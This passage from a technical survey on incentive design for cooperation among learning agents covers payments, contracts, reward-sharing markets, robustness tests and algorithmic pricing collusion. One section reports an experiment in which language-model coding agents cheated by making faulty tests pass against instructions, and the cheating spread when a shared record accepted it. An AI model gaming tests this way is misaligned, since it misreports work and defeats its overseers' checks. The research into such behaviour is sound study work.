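| | No scheme | Payment | Fine | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates, partner cooperates | 3 | 4.1 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent defects, partner cooperates | 4 | 4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
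| Agent cooperates, partner defects | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Agent defects, partner defects | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | 1 |
| Outsider's cost when both cooperate | 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |

Under the payment, the fine and the contract, cooperating brings 0.1 more than defecting in both cases, so a policy-gradient learner that used to drift towards defection now drifts towards cooperation. Once both agents cooperate, the payment costs the outsider 2.2 every round, while the fine and the contract cost nobody anything. But an outsider can fine agents only if it has the power to take their money, and a contract needs the agents' consent and someone to enforce it.

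The schemes also differ in what a cooperator gets if its partner defects anyway, perhaps because the partner is still learning. The payment and the contract give the cooperator 1.1, slightly more than mutual defection would, while the fine leaves it with 0.

A marketplace operator can get the effect of a fine without punishing anyone. If it charges each agent 1.1 per round to take part and pays each cooperator 1.1, the agents get the same rewards as under the fine, and the fees cover the payments. This works as long as the agents have a good enough reason to join.

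### What it costs to make an outcome dominant

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, asked how little an outsider can pay to bring about an outcome if it can only promise payments and can't change the rules, forbid actions or fine anyone. They assumed that the outsider can see what the agents do, that the agents believe it will pay, and that no agent uses a dominated strategy, meaning one for which some other strategy always does at least as well and sometimes better. An outcome has a *k*-implementation if some set of promises rules out every other outcome and costs the outsider at most *k* when the agents comply.

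For a single outcome *z* in a finite game, the lowest possible cost is

*k*(*z*) = the sum over all agents *i* of max [*U*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *z*₋ᵢ) − *U*ᵢ(*z*)]

where *U*ᵢ is agent *i*'s payoff and the maximum runs over its strategies *x*ᵢ. Each term is the most that one agent could gain by deviating alone. For mutual cooperation in the running game, the cost is 1 + 1 = 2. The outsider can keep to exactly 2 by paying a cooperator 1 if its partner also cooperates and slightly more than 1 if its partner defects.

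An outsider can lead agents to a Nash equilibrium at zero cost, because no agent gains by deviating from it alone. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, for example, an outsider could promise 1.1 to any agent that cooperates while its partner defects. Cooperating then yields more than defecting whether the partner cooperates (4 versus 3) or defects (1.1 versus 1), so both agents cooperate and the outsider never has to pay.

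Promises can also assign roles, which an equal exchange of rewards cannot do. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow server. An agent gets 6 for sole use of the fast server and 4 for sole use of the slow one. Sharing a server halves these rewards. The outsider promises to pay the first agent 10 if both choose the fast server, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast server is now dominant for the first agent and the slow one for the second, so they choose different servers and the outsider pays nothing.

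### Steering agents that minimise regret

A regret-minimising agent may need many rounds to stop playing a dominated action, and an outsider using payments to steer it has to pay in the meantime. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies an outsider that wants such agents to settle on a chosen equilibrium over *T* rounds while its average payment per round shrinks towards zero.

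Payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and an outsider pays an agent only when it plays its part in the chosen equilibrium. The agent gets a small bonus α if everyone else does the same, and 1 + α if someone else deviates. The larger payment makes up for anything the agent could lose when others deviate. Playing its part is then better than any alternative by at least α in every round, so each deviation adds at least α to the agent's regret. Since regret grows slowly, deviations must become rare.

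A small bonus costs little, but it lets agents deviate for longer, and the outsider has to compensate their partners each time. For learners whose total regret over *T* rounds grows like √*T*, the best balance in Zhang and colleagues' analysis is a bonus α proportional to *T*^(−1/4). The average payment and the frequency of deviations then shrink at least that fast as *T* grows. If the game lasts 16 times as long, the bound on the average payment halves, while the bound on the total payment grows eightfold.

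No fixed total budget is enough for every game length, because the learners could stay at a bad equilibrium, leave it only when the outsider's offers made leaving profitable, and return once the money ran out, without breaking their regret guarantee.

Games with several moves are harder to steer if the outsider sees only the moves the agents make, and not what they would have done at points the game didn't reach. Zhang and colleagues built a Stag Hunt for many players in which the useful payments are made at points that play rarely reaches, so each payment has to be large. No fixed cap on payments per round works for all such games, but a cap that grows slowly with the number of rounds, *T*, does.

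The average payment can shrink to zero only because the target is already an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if two learners cooperate in almost every round, each could have earned almost 4 per round by always defecting. Their regret can stay low only if the outsider keeps paying each of them about 1 per round, for a total of about 2, as in Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula.

### Planners that learn what to pay

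An outsider may not know in advance which incentives will work. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, let a planning agent learn them. After seeing what two learners do, the planner gives each an extra reward of between −3 and 3. It tries to maximise social welfare, which excludes the extra rewards, so its choices matter only through what the learners learn from them. The planner therefore looks one learning step ahead and maximises

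*V*(θ₁ + Δθ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) − *c* · (size of the extra rewards)

where *V* is social welfare, θ₁ and θ₂ are the learners' policies, Δθ₁ and Δθ₂ are their next updates, and *c* is a cost weight. Like LOLA, the planner differentiates through other agents' updates, but it does so for the group's benefit.

In the running game, welfare is 2 + 2*x* + 2*y*, where *x* and *y* are the two agents' probabilities of cooperating, so the planner always wants both to rise. Suppose it adds *p* to an agent's reward for cooperating and subtracts *q* for defecting. This changes the slope the agent follows from −1 to −1 + *p* + *q*, so *p* + *q* must be greater than 1 for the slope to become positive.

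The planner's cost term, which counts punishments as well as rewards, determines how it mixes the two. If an agent cooperates 25 per cent of the time, a reward of 1.1 for cooperating costs 0.28 per round on average, and a punishment of 1.1 for defecting costs 0.83. Once the agent cooperates 99 per cent of the time, the reward costs 1.09 and the punishment 0.01. In the experiments, the planner rewarded cooperation at first, but later stopped and relied on punishments, which it rarely had to use.

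The table shows how often both agents cooperated at the end of training, averaged over ten runs. Each agent began by cooperating 25 per cent of the time. The Prisoner's Dilemma uses the payoffs from the running example. The last column shows the result after another 4,000 episodes of training without the planner.

| Game | No planner | After 4,000 episodes with the planner | After another 4,000 without it |
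|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

In the Stag Hunt, cooperation continued after the planner was removed because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of that game. A temporary planner can be enough in such games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection was dominant again without the planner, and the agents relearned it. Results in Chicken varied widely between runs, with one or both agents going back to defecting.

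Baumann and colleagues also tested a planner that could only move rewards from one agent to the other, as a contract does. Mutual cooperation still reached 91 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 99 per cent in Chicken, but only 69 per cent in the Stag Hunt, with large differences between runs. They suggest that cooperation in the Stag Hunt requires making mutual defection less attractive, which redistribution can't do because it leaves the agents' total reward unchanged.

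These results depend on the planner having accurate information about the effects of its incentives. When it had to estimate those effects from sampled play, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma dropped to 61 per cent, and the average extra reward per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31.

In *Managing multiple agents by automatically adjusting incentives*, Akatsuka, Teramoto and Courville (2024) trained a similar manager with ordinary reinforcement learning in a simulated supply chain. Three factories buy parts from a cheap supplier with little capacity or an expensive one with plenty. All three earn a bonus if the chain delivers at least 80 per cent of orders on time, but each does better if the others make the expensive purchases. The manager can subsidise purchases from either supplier, and it is trained to maximise the factories' total reward minus the subsidies.

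Without the manager, the factories bought mostly from the cheap supplier and averaged a score of 0.505. Adding the manager led them to buy more from the expensive supplier and raised their average to 0.617 before subsidies. The subsidies added only about 0.008 per factory, so the manager paid out about 7 per cent of the gain. Such a manager suits an organisation that shares in the factories' profits and can afford to return some of them.

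Akatsuka and colleagues acknowledged that they assumed simple learners, and that cleverer agents might try to exploit the manager. Baumann and colleagues' planner looks vulnerable in the same way. It pays for cooperation while cooperation is rare, so an agent that understood this could withhold cooperation to keep the payments coming.

Both methods need a formula for welfare, which may be hard to write down if the aim is for a group to survive shocks. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, inferred the incentives from examples. They scored groups of apple harvesters by comparing four measures with and without a disruption: the agents' consumption, the apples left, inequality, and the wait between meals. The harmonic mean of these scores penalises a group that does badly on any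 one of them. If three scores are 1 and the fourth is 0.25, the harmonic mean is 0.57, while the ordinary mean is 0.81.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues then fitted a reward function that gives higher totals to more resilient episodes, and used it to train new agents. Mixing this reward with the agents' own rewards sustained the group and made it less likely to exhaust the apples. They built the reward into agents they controlled, but it depends only on the state of the environment, so an outsider that could observe the state could in principle provide it instead.

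### Payments from one agent to another

Agents can also pay each other. In the running game, a partner's cooperation raises an agent's reward by 3 and lowers the partner's own by only 1, so any payment between 1 and 3 would leave both better off. Researchers have tried adding an action, called gifting, that passes some of an agent's reward to another agent. Christoffersen and colleagues, whose contracts appear below, cite a proof that gifting can't change a game's Nash equilibria. Once the partner has cooperated, a selfish agent gains nothing by paying for it, and a partner that expects this won't cooperate.

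Gifting is also hard to learn. An ordinary learner looks for actions that raise its reward within an episode, but a gift pays off only after the recipient has learned from it, perhaps many episodes later. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, therefore separated the decision about payments from the agent's other actions. Their agent, LIO, has an incentive function that takes in what the agent observes and what the others do, and sets a reward for each of them. Training repeats four steps:

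1. The agents play an episode and pay each other according to their incentive functions.
2. Each agent updates its policy using its own rewards plus those it received.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to raise the reward it got from the environment in the second episode, minus a penalty for the amount it gave away in the first.

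Two LIO agents learned to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and Yang and colleagues proved that an exact version of the method always leads to cooperation there. In their Escape Room game, one agent must pull a lever, losing 1, so that another can leave through a door and collect 10. LIO agents came close to the best total of 9, while agents with a gifting action did so only in some runs. In a two-agent version of Clean Up, one LIO agent cleaned the river while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. At several points in training, the picker gave larger rewards for successful cleaning than for shots that missed the waste.

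The agents don't share the gains fairly if only one can pay. When Yang and colleagues paired LIO with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the learner cooperated and LIO defected. With the running game's payoffs and a payment of 1.1, LIO's principal would get 2.9 and the other principal would get 1.1, barely more than under mutual defection. If both agents pay 1.1 for cooperation, the payments cancel and each principal gets 3.

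An agent using LIO must observe the other agents' actions, and also their observations and rewards if it has to model how they learn. Recipients can't refuse a payment. Real payments between separate principals would also require someone to transfer the money, because training penalizes the giver's incentive function for payments but doesn't deduct them from the reward that the giver's policy learns from.

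### Incentives that adjust to the size of the rewards

An incentive of 1.1 is no longer enough if every payoff in the running game is multiplied by ten, because an agent then gains 10 by defecting. The game is still the same dilemma, but a LIO agent that can give at most 3, the limit Yang and colleagues set for their Prisoner's Dilemma, could no longer offset that gain. Rewards can change like this when sensors wear out, demand shifts or agents move from simulation into real use.

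Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, proposed a method called DRIVE, which bases the incentive on the agents' current rewards. An agent whose latest reward is at least as good as it expected reports that reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with a difference, its own average reward so far minus the reported one. The agent's final reward is then

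*u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (lowest difference it sent) + (lowest difference it received)

where a missing difference counts as zero. Suppose that in the running game one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator. The defector reports 4, and the cooperator, whose average is 0, replies with −4. The defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 4, so they have swapped rewards. Cooperating now beats defecting by 3 to 0 against a cooperator and by 4 to 1 against a defector. If all the payoffs are ten times as large, so are the differences, and the incentive still works.

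The full swap takes time. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, one defection lowers the exploited agent's average only to 2.7, and the defector also ends up with 2.7, just 0.3 less than it would have got by cooperating. The loss grows if it keeps defecting. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that a single unlucky step wouldn't trigger a large transfer.

Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with other methods in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins with two and four agents, and Harvest with 12. With steady rewards, DRIVE did about as well as MATE, an earlier method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. MATE needs a token worth at least 1 in the running example, and at least 10 if the payoffs are ten times as large. When the rewards grew, decayed, jumped or oscillated during training, MATE's cooperation deteriorated in almost every case, while DRIVE's lasted apart from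 short dips when the rewards were close to zero.

DRIVE depends on honest reports. A defector that doesn't report its reward keeps its 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Altmann and colleagues argue that an agent gains no stable advantage by staying silent, because it gives up the benefits of the exchange. But in the running game, two cooperators exchange differences of zero, so a selfish principal would lose nothing by switching the reports off. Its agent could then exploit its partner until the partner learned to defect. False replies can also remove a penalty or impose an undeserved one. The method therefore suits agents whose software one designer controls, or whose reports someone can check.

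### Contracts that agents propose and sign

A binding contract removes the weakness of gifting, because an agent that has signed can't later withhold a promised transfer. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, define a contract as a rule that moves reward between agents depending on the state of the game and their actions, without changing the total. One agent proposes a contract before play begins. If every other agent accepts, the transfers happen automatically. If any agent refuses, they all play the original game. Agents can still defect after signing, but the transfers specified in the contract then apply.

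In the running example, both agents would sign the contract that makes a lone defector pay 1.1, because each can expect 3 with it and 1 without it. An agent can't profit by staying out while others sign, because a single refusal cancels the contract for everyone.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if the agents can observe everything and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium maximises social welfare. But the proposer takes the entire gain. A contract can include a fee for signing, and in the running game the proposer could ask for 2. The other agent would then get 3 − 2 = 1, the same as if it refused, and the proposer would get 5. A designer can limit the transfers to make the split fairer, though this may reduce welfare. Letting several agents propose contracts is not a simple fix, because the welfare guarantee no longer holds.

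An alternative is a contract that requires particular actions. Willis and colleagues note that such contracts are burdensome because an agent has to specify what it would agree to for every combination of actions in every state. Agents may also refuse to sign them. In Clean Up, for example, no selfish agent would commit to cleaning the river unless paid.

The experiments used contracts with a single adjustable number. In Clean Up, the number set how much the other agents together paid an agent for each piece of waste it removed, up to 0.2. In Harvest, it set the penalty for picking an apple where few other apples were left, up to 10. In a traffic game, an ambulance lost 100 for every step of delay, while the cars in front of it lost 1. The ambulance could offer to pay the cars to let it through. Without a payment, the best outcome for the group would leave the cars worse off.

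In the Prisoner's Dilemma, groups of two, four and eight agents all reached the best possible total with contracts, while selfish training and gifting ended in poor equilibria. In larger groups playing Clean Up, ordinary training with contracts did badly, probably because agents had to judge proposals before they knew how the group would play under them. Christoffersen and colleagues solved this by training in two stages. The agents first played under randomly drawn contracts and learned what each was worth to them. Then their play was frozen while they learned which contracts to propose and accept. In the three more complex games, this method beat selfish training and did at least as well as a central controller, often better, except in two-agent Harvest, where selfish training did best because there was hardly any conflict to resolve.

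The researchers wrote each family of contracts by hand, which required knowing in advance that dirty rivers and overpicked patches were the problem. The environment enforced the contracts, so the agents could not break them.

### Markets for actions and for shares of reward

In *Stochastic Market Games*, Schmid, Belzner and colleagues (2022) replaced the single proposal with continuous trading. In their action market, an agent can offer another a set price for a particular action, which the other earns by taking that action. An offer of 1.1 for cooperation in the running game would work like a gift that the giver can't withhold. The environment checks what happened and records the debt, but an agent pays only when it has earned a positive reward, so debts can remain unpaid at the end of an episode.

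Schmid and colleagues allowed each agent to make only one offer at a time because the number of possible offers grows quickly. Even with this limit, by their formula, an agent with six ordinary actions in a group of 16 would have 546 combinations of action and offer to choose from.

Their other market lets agents trade shares in each other's future rewards, with no conditions on behaviour. Kölle, Matheis and colleagues tested several versions of this idea in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (2023), using a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, mutual cooperation gives each agent −1, mutual defection gives each −2, and a lone defector gets 0 while its partner gets −3.

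In one version, each agent chose every round whether to cooperate and whether to share rewards. The agents split the rewards equally only if both chose to share. Both learned to defect. An agent could still exploit a cooperative partner by defecting and refusing to share in the same round.

The agents learned to cooperate when they traded reward shares that they kept from round to round. A trade needed both agents' consent, so neither could take back its own shares just before defecting. With trades of 50 per cent, learning was slow, and the agents drifted towards mutual defection before they recovered. With trades of 10 per cent, they ended up with about 40 per cent of their own rewards and 60 per cent of their partner's. By the calculation used earlier for reward exchange, cooperation becomes dominant in this game once agents keep less than two-thirds of their own rewards, so the agents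 had to complete four 10 per cent trades before cooperating was worthwhile.

Agents can hold shares in each other's earnings without anyone having to decide what counts as defection, as a contract about actions requires. But each agent's earnings must be reported honestly, because a principal that hides its earnings can collect its partner's dividends without paying its own.

### What takes the place of trust

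Agents don't need to trust each other if a planner pays them to cooperate, but the planner needs money. A learning agent that responds only to rewards it has received must receive some payments before it changes its behaviour, whereas a person might act on a credible promise of a payment that never has to be made, as Monderer and Tennenholtz assumed. The planner therefore needs funds for the learning period even in a Stag Hunt, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma it needs a permanent budget or the power to fine.

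Fines, payments and contracts about actions all depend on someone verifying what the agents did. If an enforcer detects only half of all lone defections, the transfer in the running game must exceed 2 instead of 1 to have the same effect. The larger transfer costs nothing extra while both agents cooperate. Such errors make rewards more expensive even then. If half of all defectors can pass as cooperators, the payment for cooperation must also exceed 2, so the planner pays just over 4 per round when both cooperate, instead of just over 2.

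Contracts and share markets need an enforcer that can move rewards against an agent's will. A platform could do this by holding a deposit of 1.1 from each agent and passing a lone defector's deposit to its partner. The principals would then have to trust the platform to hold the deposits and judge who defected, but they wouldn't have to trust each other. Gifting, LIO and DRIVE include no such enforcer, so rival principals could rely on them only if someone else guaranteed the payments and, for DRIVE, the reports.

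## Testing whether the cooperation holds

Agents that cooperate at the end of training may cooperate only with the partners they trained with. Most of the failures described so far appeared when an agent met an unfamiliar partner, such as a selfish learner or a shaper trained by another method. A designer can run five tests for such failures before deployment. All five should score agents by the principals' true payoffs, because an altruistic agent can get a high training score while a partner exploits it.

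| Test | What to run | What to measure | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish best response | Freeze the agents and train a new selfish learner against them | Payoffs of the learner and of the frozen agents | The learner beats a cooperator's payoff, or the frozen agents earn less than selfish agents earn among themselves |
| One principal retrains | Let every agent keep learning, and let one principal change its agent's objective and algorithm | That principal's payoff, including the learning period | The principal gains by leaving the design |
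| Unfamiliar partners | Pair the agents with agents from other developers and other training runs, and with fixed rules | Payoffs of both sides in each pairing | The agents cooperate only with copies, or strangers exploit them |
| Group size | Use smaller and larger groups than in training | Payoff per agent at each size | Cooperation collapses beyond some size |
| Random seeds | Repeat the whole training process | Share of runs that end in cooperation | Some runs end in defection, even if the average looks good |

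In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, a design passes the first test if no learner gets more than 3 per round and the frozen agents never average much less than 1. These limits follow from the Cooperative AI Foundation's tests for stability and robustness.

### Finding the most profitable deviation

Testing the frozen agents only against a partner that always defects can miss ways to exploit them. Suppose the agents use a forgiving version of tit-for-tat and defect only after two defections in a row. A partner that always defects gets 4 twice and then 1 in every later round, which makes the design look safe. A partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating never triggers the punishment, so it averages 3.5 per round and leaves the agent with 1.5.

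*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) found the same gap in simulated sellers that had learned their prices by Q-learning. With learning switched off, undercutting the partner for one period lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, but the best deviation, calculated by dynamic programming, raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. In a small game, a designer can use dynamic programming to calculate the best response exactly.

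In larger games the designer has to train an adversary, and a weak adversary's failure to exploit the design proves little. The Melting Pot suite includes "exploiters", selfish agents trained directly on a test for a billion steps. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) listed 16 tests in which an exploiter did no better than an agent acting at random. In five of these, an exploiter with a different learning algorithm then did well. It is therefore worth attacking a design with several algorithms before concluding that nobody can exploit it.

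The second test should be broader, since a principal can change its agent's objective as well as its learning method. The agent that got 3.2 against a matcher had an unusual objective, which a principal would not find by training on its own payoff. A principal may also install a stronger learner. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review, describes an experiment in which a pricing agent with a neural network exploited a slower Q-learner instead of keeping prices high with it. The test should also include shapers.

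The length of the test matters because a deviation can benefit an agent's principal in a short deployment but not in a long one. If a retrained agent gains 1 per round for 100 rounds and then loses 2 per round once the others have adapted, its principal is ahead until round 150.

### How Melting Pot keeps test partners separate

Melting Pot tests agents with partners they did not meet in training, just as machine learning systems are usually tested on data they did not see in training. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) call the physical game, with its map and rules, the substrate. Developers may train in it as much as they like. The agents they submit form the focal population. At test time, these agents meet an unfamiliar background population and can't update their policies.

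To build the background population, the researchers trained bots to pursue particular events in the game and then combined the resulting behaviours with simple code. One bot in Clean Up, for instance, cleans the river only while others are cleaning. The tests come in three forms:

- In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority, and the test is whether their cooperation survives a few strangers.
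- In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to fit in with the strangers' conventions.
- In universalization mode, copies of a single focal agent fill every place, which exposes agents that rely on others to do a particular job.

Leibo and colleagues compared selfish agents with "prosocial" ones, which were trained on the group's average reward. In two coordination games, one of them a Stag Hunt, some prosocial agents did as well as selfish ones during training, but when they played with strangers their scores were closer to those of random play. They had only practised cooperating, so defectors could exploit them. Prosocial agents also did worse than selfish ones overall, although in Clean Up they were the only agents that learned to do significantly better than random.

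Agapiou and colleagues expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 tests and again found that prosocial agents did worse on average, but this time they did best in several social dilemmas, including versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Commons Harvest. So a low average score over a suite doesn't rule out a team reward, and a designer needs results from games that resemble the intended use.

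Rescaled scores can mislead. Melting Pot rescales results so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. In Coins, random play did so badly that every other method appeared to do well, although the raw payoffs would have made it obvious that none had learned to cooperate.

### Agents that cooperate only with their own kind

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, reported on a 2023 competition that used four of the games and 51 held-out tests. Eight of the 23 teams in the final scored above 1, which meant they beat the best published baseline. The winning entry used handwritten rules for each game instead of learned behaviour, and in some games the rules began with a way for its agents to recognise one another.

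In Territory, where agents claim walls and can eliminate each other, the winner's agents opened with a fixed sequence of turns and beams. They treated any neighbour that did not perform the sequence as an outsider and tried to attack it. This is a hand-coded version of the secret handshake from evolutionary models. In Clean Up, the agents lined up along the west wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water left to clean.

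The scoring rule rewarded such behaviour because it counted only the focal agents' returns. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates with its copies and defects against everyone else gets 3 from a copy and 4 from a cooperative stranger. An agent that cooperates with both gets 3 each time, so it would rank lower. If the score counted both players' returns in the encounter with the stranger, the second agent would rank higher, with a total of 6 against 4. In the contest, teams with high focal returns often left the background agents with low ones. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that future contests should use several measures of welfare.

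A reanalysis by Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Beyond the high score*, supports the same conclusion. They estimated each entry's abilities from its results on tests that differed in whether they required skills such as reciprocity. High-scoring entries did especially well on tests that required none of these skills, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocating and following conventions. The estimates are rough because some skills were needed in only a few tests, but they suggest that the ranking measured general competence as much as cooperation.

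The problem persisted in 2026, when different shaping methods mostly did badly against each other in Lee and colleagues' tournament. Training with varied partners, as Weis and colleagues did, addresses one cause, but the designer still has to exclude some kinds of partner from training so that the agent can be tested with unfamiliar ones.

### Group sizes and random seeds

Cooperation can depend on group size even if the designer never considered it a condition. In Commons Harvest, selfish agents sustained the apples only in groups of up to four, so a test at the training size alone could have shown cooperation either holding or failing, depending on that size. The designer should test a range of group sizes to find where payoffs drop, ideally with a Schelling diagram for each size, and can vary the scale of the rewards in the same runs.

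The more seeds a designer uses, the rarer the failures they can expect to see. About a quarter of Piche and colleagues' training runs with language models ended in selfish play. If a design fails that often, there is a 42 per cent chance that three runs, the number Agapiou and colleagues used for each method, will all succeed. With 11 runs, that chance falls to 4 per cent. Detecting a failure rate of 10 per cent with similar confidence takes 29 runs.

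Averaging across runs hides such failures. If nine runs end at 3 and one ends at 1, the average is 2.8, which looks like slightly imperfect cooperation even though one run in ten failed completely.

### Language-model agents among strangers

A successor to the Melting Pot contest tested language-model agents in Concordia, a simulator where agents talk and act in text. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the five settings. In one, merchants haggle over fruit. In another, workers decide whether to strike, knowing that a strike will succeed only if enough of them join. Twenty-five teams submitted code that controlled how an agent used a language model, which was Google's Gemma 2 9B for every team.

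The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five entries clearly beat the baseline, a simple "rational" agent. Scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered expected scores by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several entrants reported much better results on the published scenarios than on the held-out ones.

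Gemma 2 9B is a small model from 2024, so the average score is a poor guide to what agents can do now. The drop between published and held-out scenarios is probably the more lasting finding, because a similar drop occurred in Melting Pot with entirely different agents.

The contest could not show whether stronger reasoning raises or lowers cooperation, because every team used the same model. In theory, it could do either. A selfish agent that reasons better is more likely to notice that defection is dominant in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but also that cooperation pays in a long game against a tit-for-tat partner. The effect should depend on the game and the agent's objective, so a designer has to repeat the tests whenever the model or its reasoning setting changes.

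### How accepted cheating spreads

Language-model agents can change one another's behaviour without training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents working on programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and required them to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

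Among agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, 94 per cent of these agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

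Catching cheats was not enough to stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats and the reviewer's labels also cheated. When the record showed that an audit had reversed an acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Warnings from honest teammates worked best before a cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one marked as accepted in the record.

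Vaid also planted one persistent cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and the record accepted nothing. On one problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. On another, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

These results apply only partly to defection in games. The task was not a social dilemma, because an agent that cheated took nothing from the others. Agents may also have cheated partly because they saw code that worked when every honest solution failed, whereas an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma already knows how to defect. The sense that the system permits the behaviour might carry over to games. When agents working alone were told only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that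 had an empty record and no such message.

A designer can test whether defection spreads by planting an agent whose defections the platform visibly accepts, then measuring how the other agents treat partners that have always cooperated. If the others defect only against the planted agent, they are reciprocating, but if they also start defecting against those cooperative partners, defection is spreading.

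### Cooperation at the expense of outsiders

A price cartel could pass all five tests. Its members earn more together than apart, a firm that leaves may gain nothing, and the arrangement may survive new members. The tests don't measure the harm to customers because customers are not among the principals.

The Cournot example from the discussion of delegation shows how much this matters. In that example, the price is 1 minus total output and the unit cost is 1/2. The customers' gain is what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay, which here equals half the square of total output.

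| | Price | Firms' joint profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms maximise joint profit | 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Each manager maximises its own firm's profit | 0.67 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.111 |
| Owners also reward revenue | 0.60 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.120 |

If only the firms count, joint profit maximisation is the best of the three and rewarding revenue is the worst. The order reverses when customers count equally, so rewarding revenue, which looked like a failure of cooperation between owners, gives the best overall outcome in the table. A designer should therefore decide whose payoffs count before running any test, and record outsiders' payoffs alongside the principals'.

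Learning agents can reach high prices without anyone intending it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated competing sellers that set prices by Q-learning in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Each agent could respond to the previous period's prices and learned only from its own profits. The agents consistently arrived at prices above the competitive level without communicating. When one agent cut its price, the other also cut its price for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to high prices. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a learned punishment that kept the agents from undercutting each other.

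Later work mostly accepts that prices are high but disputes the explanation. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* concludes from the profitable deviations it found that the agents keep prices high because they never try those deviations. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that high prices can emerge and persist without any punishment, so a regulator who looks for punishment could miss them. By contrast, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that more advanced algorithms sometimes learn high prices much faster, and that in those runs each agent's strategy is a best response to the other's, so undercutting would not increase its profit.

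It is also uncertain how far the simulations apply to real markets. The 2025 review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* found little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. It cites experiments in which high prices broke down when agents explored enough or moved to a market they had not trained in. But *Learning to Charge More* cites a field study of petrol stations in which pricing software raised margins only in markets with more than one station. That pattern is hard to explain if the software only helps each station understand its customers.

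Price matters more to customers than the dispute about punishment. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes the view that the harm comes from high prices, however the agents learned them. A test for harm should therefore compare prices with the competitive level, which requires knowing the sellers' costs. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) warns that without cost data, auditors can mistake high prices for competitive prices at higher costs.

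The choice of learning rule can help keep prices competitive. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes simulations in which Q-learners priced competitively if they learned what every possible price would have earned, and charged more if they learned only from the prices they had tried. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) reports a stronger guarantee, that two sellers' average price must converge to the competitive one if their swap regret vanishes. Vanishing swap regret means that neither seller could have gained by consistently replacing one of its prices with another.

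### When delegation leaves only one outcome

A regulator may not control the learning rules, and principals might hand their decisions to a common platform that coordinates them. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, asked which games still have only one possible outcome when players can delegate in this way. They considered a weak intermediary, which can't punish a player that leaves, and a strong one, which can direct all the other players to punish the one that left.

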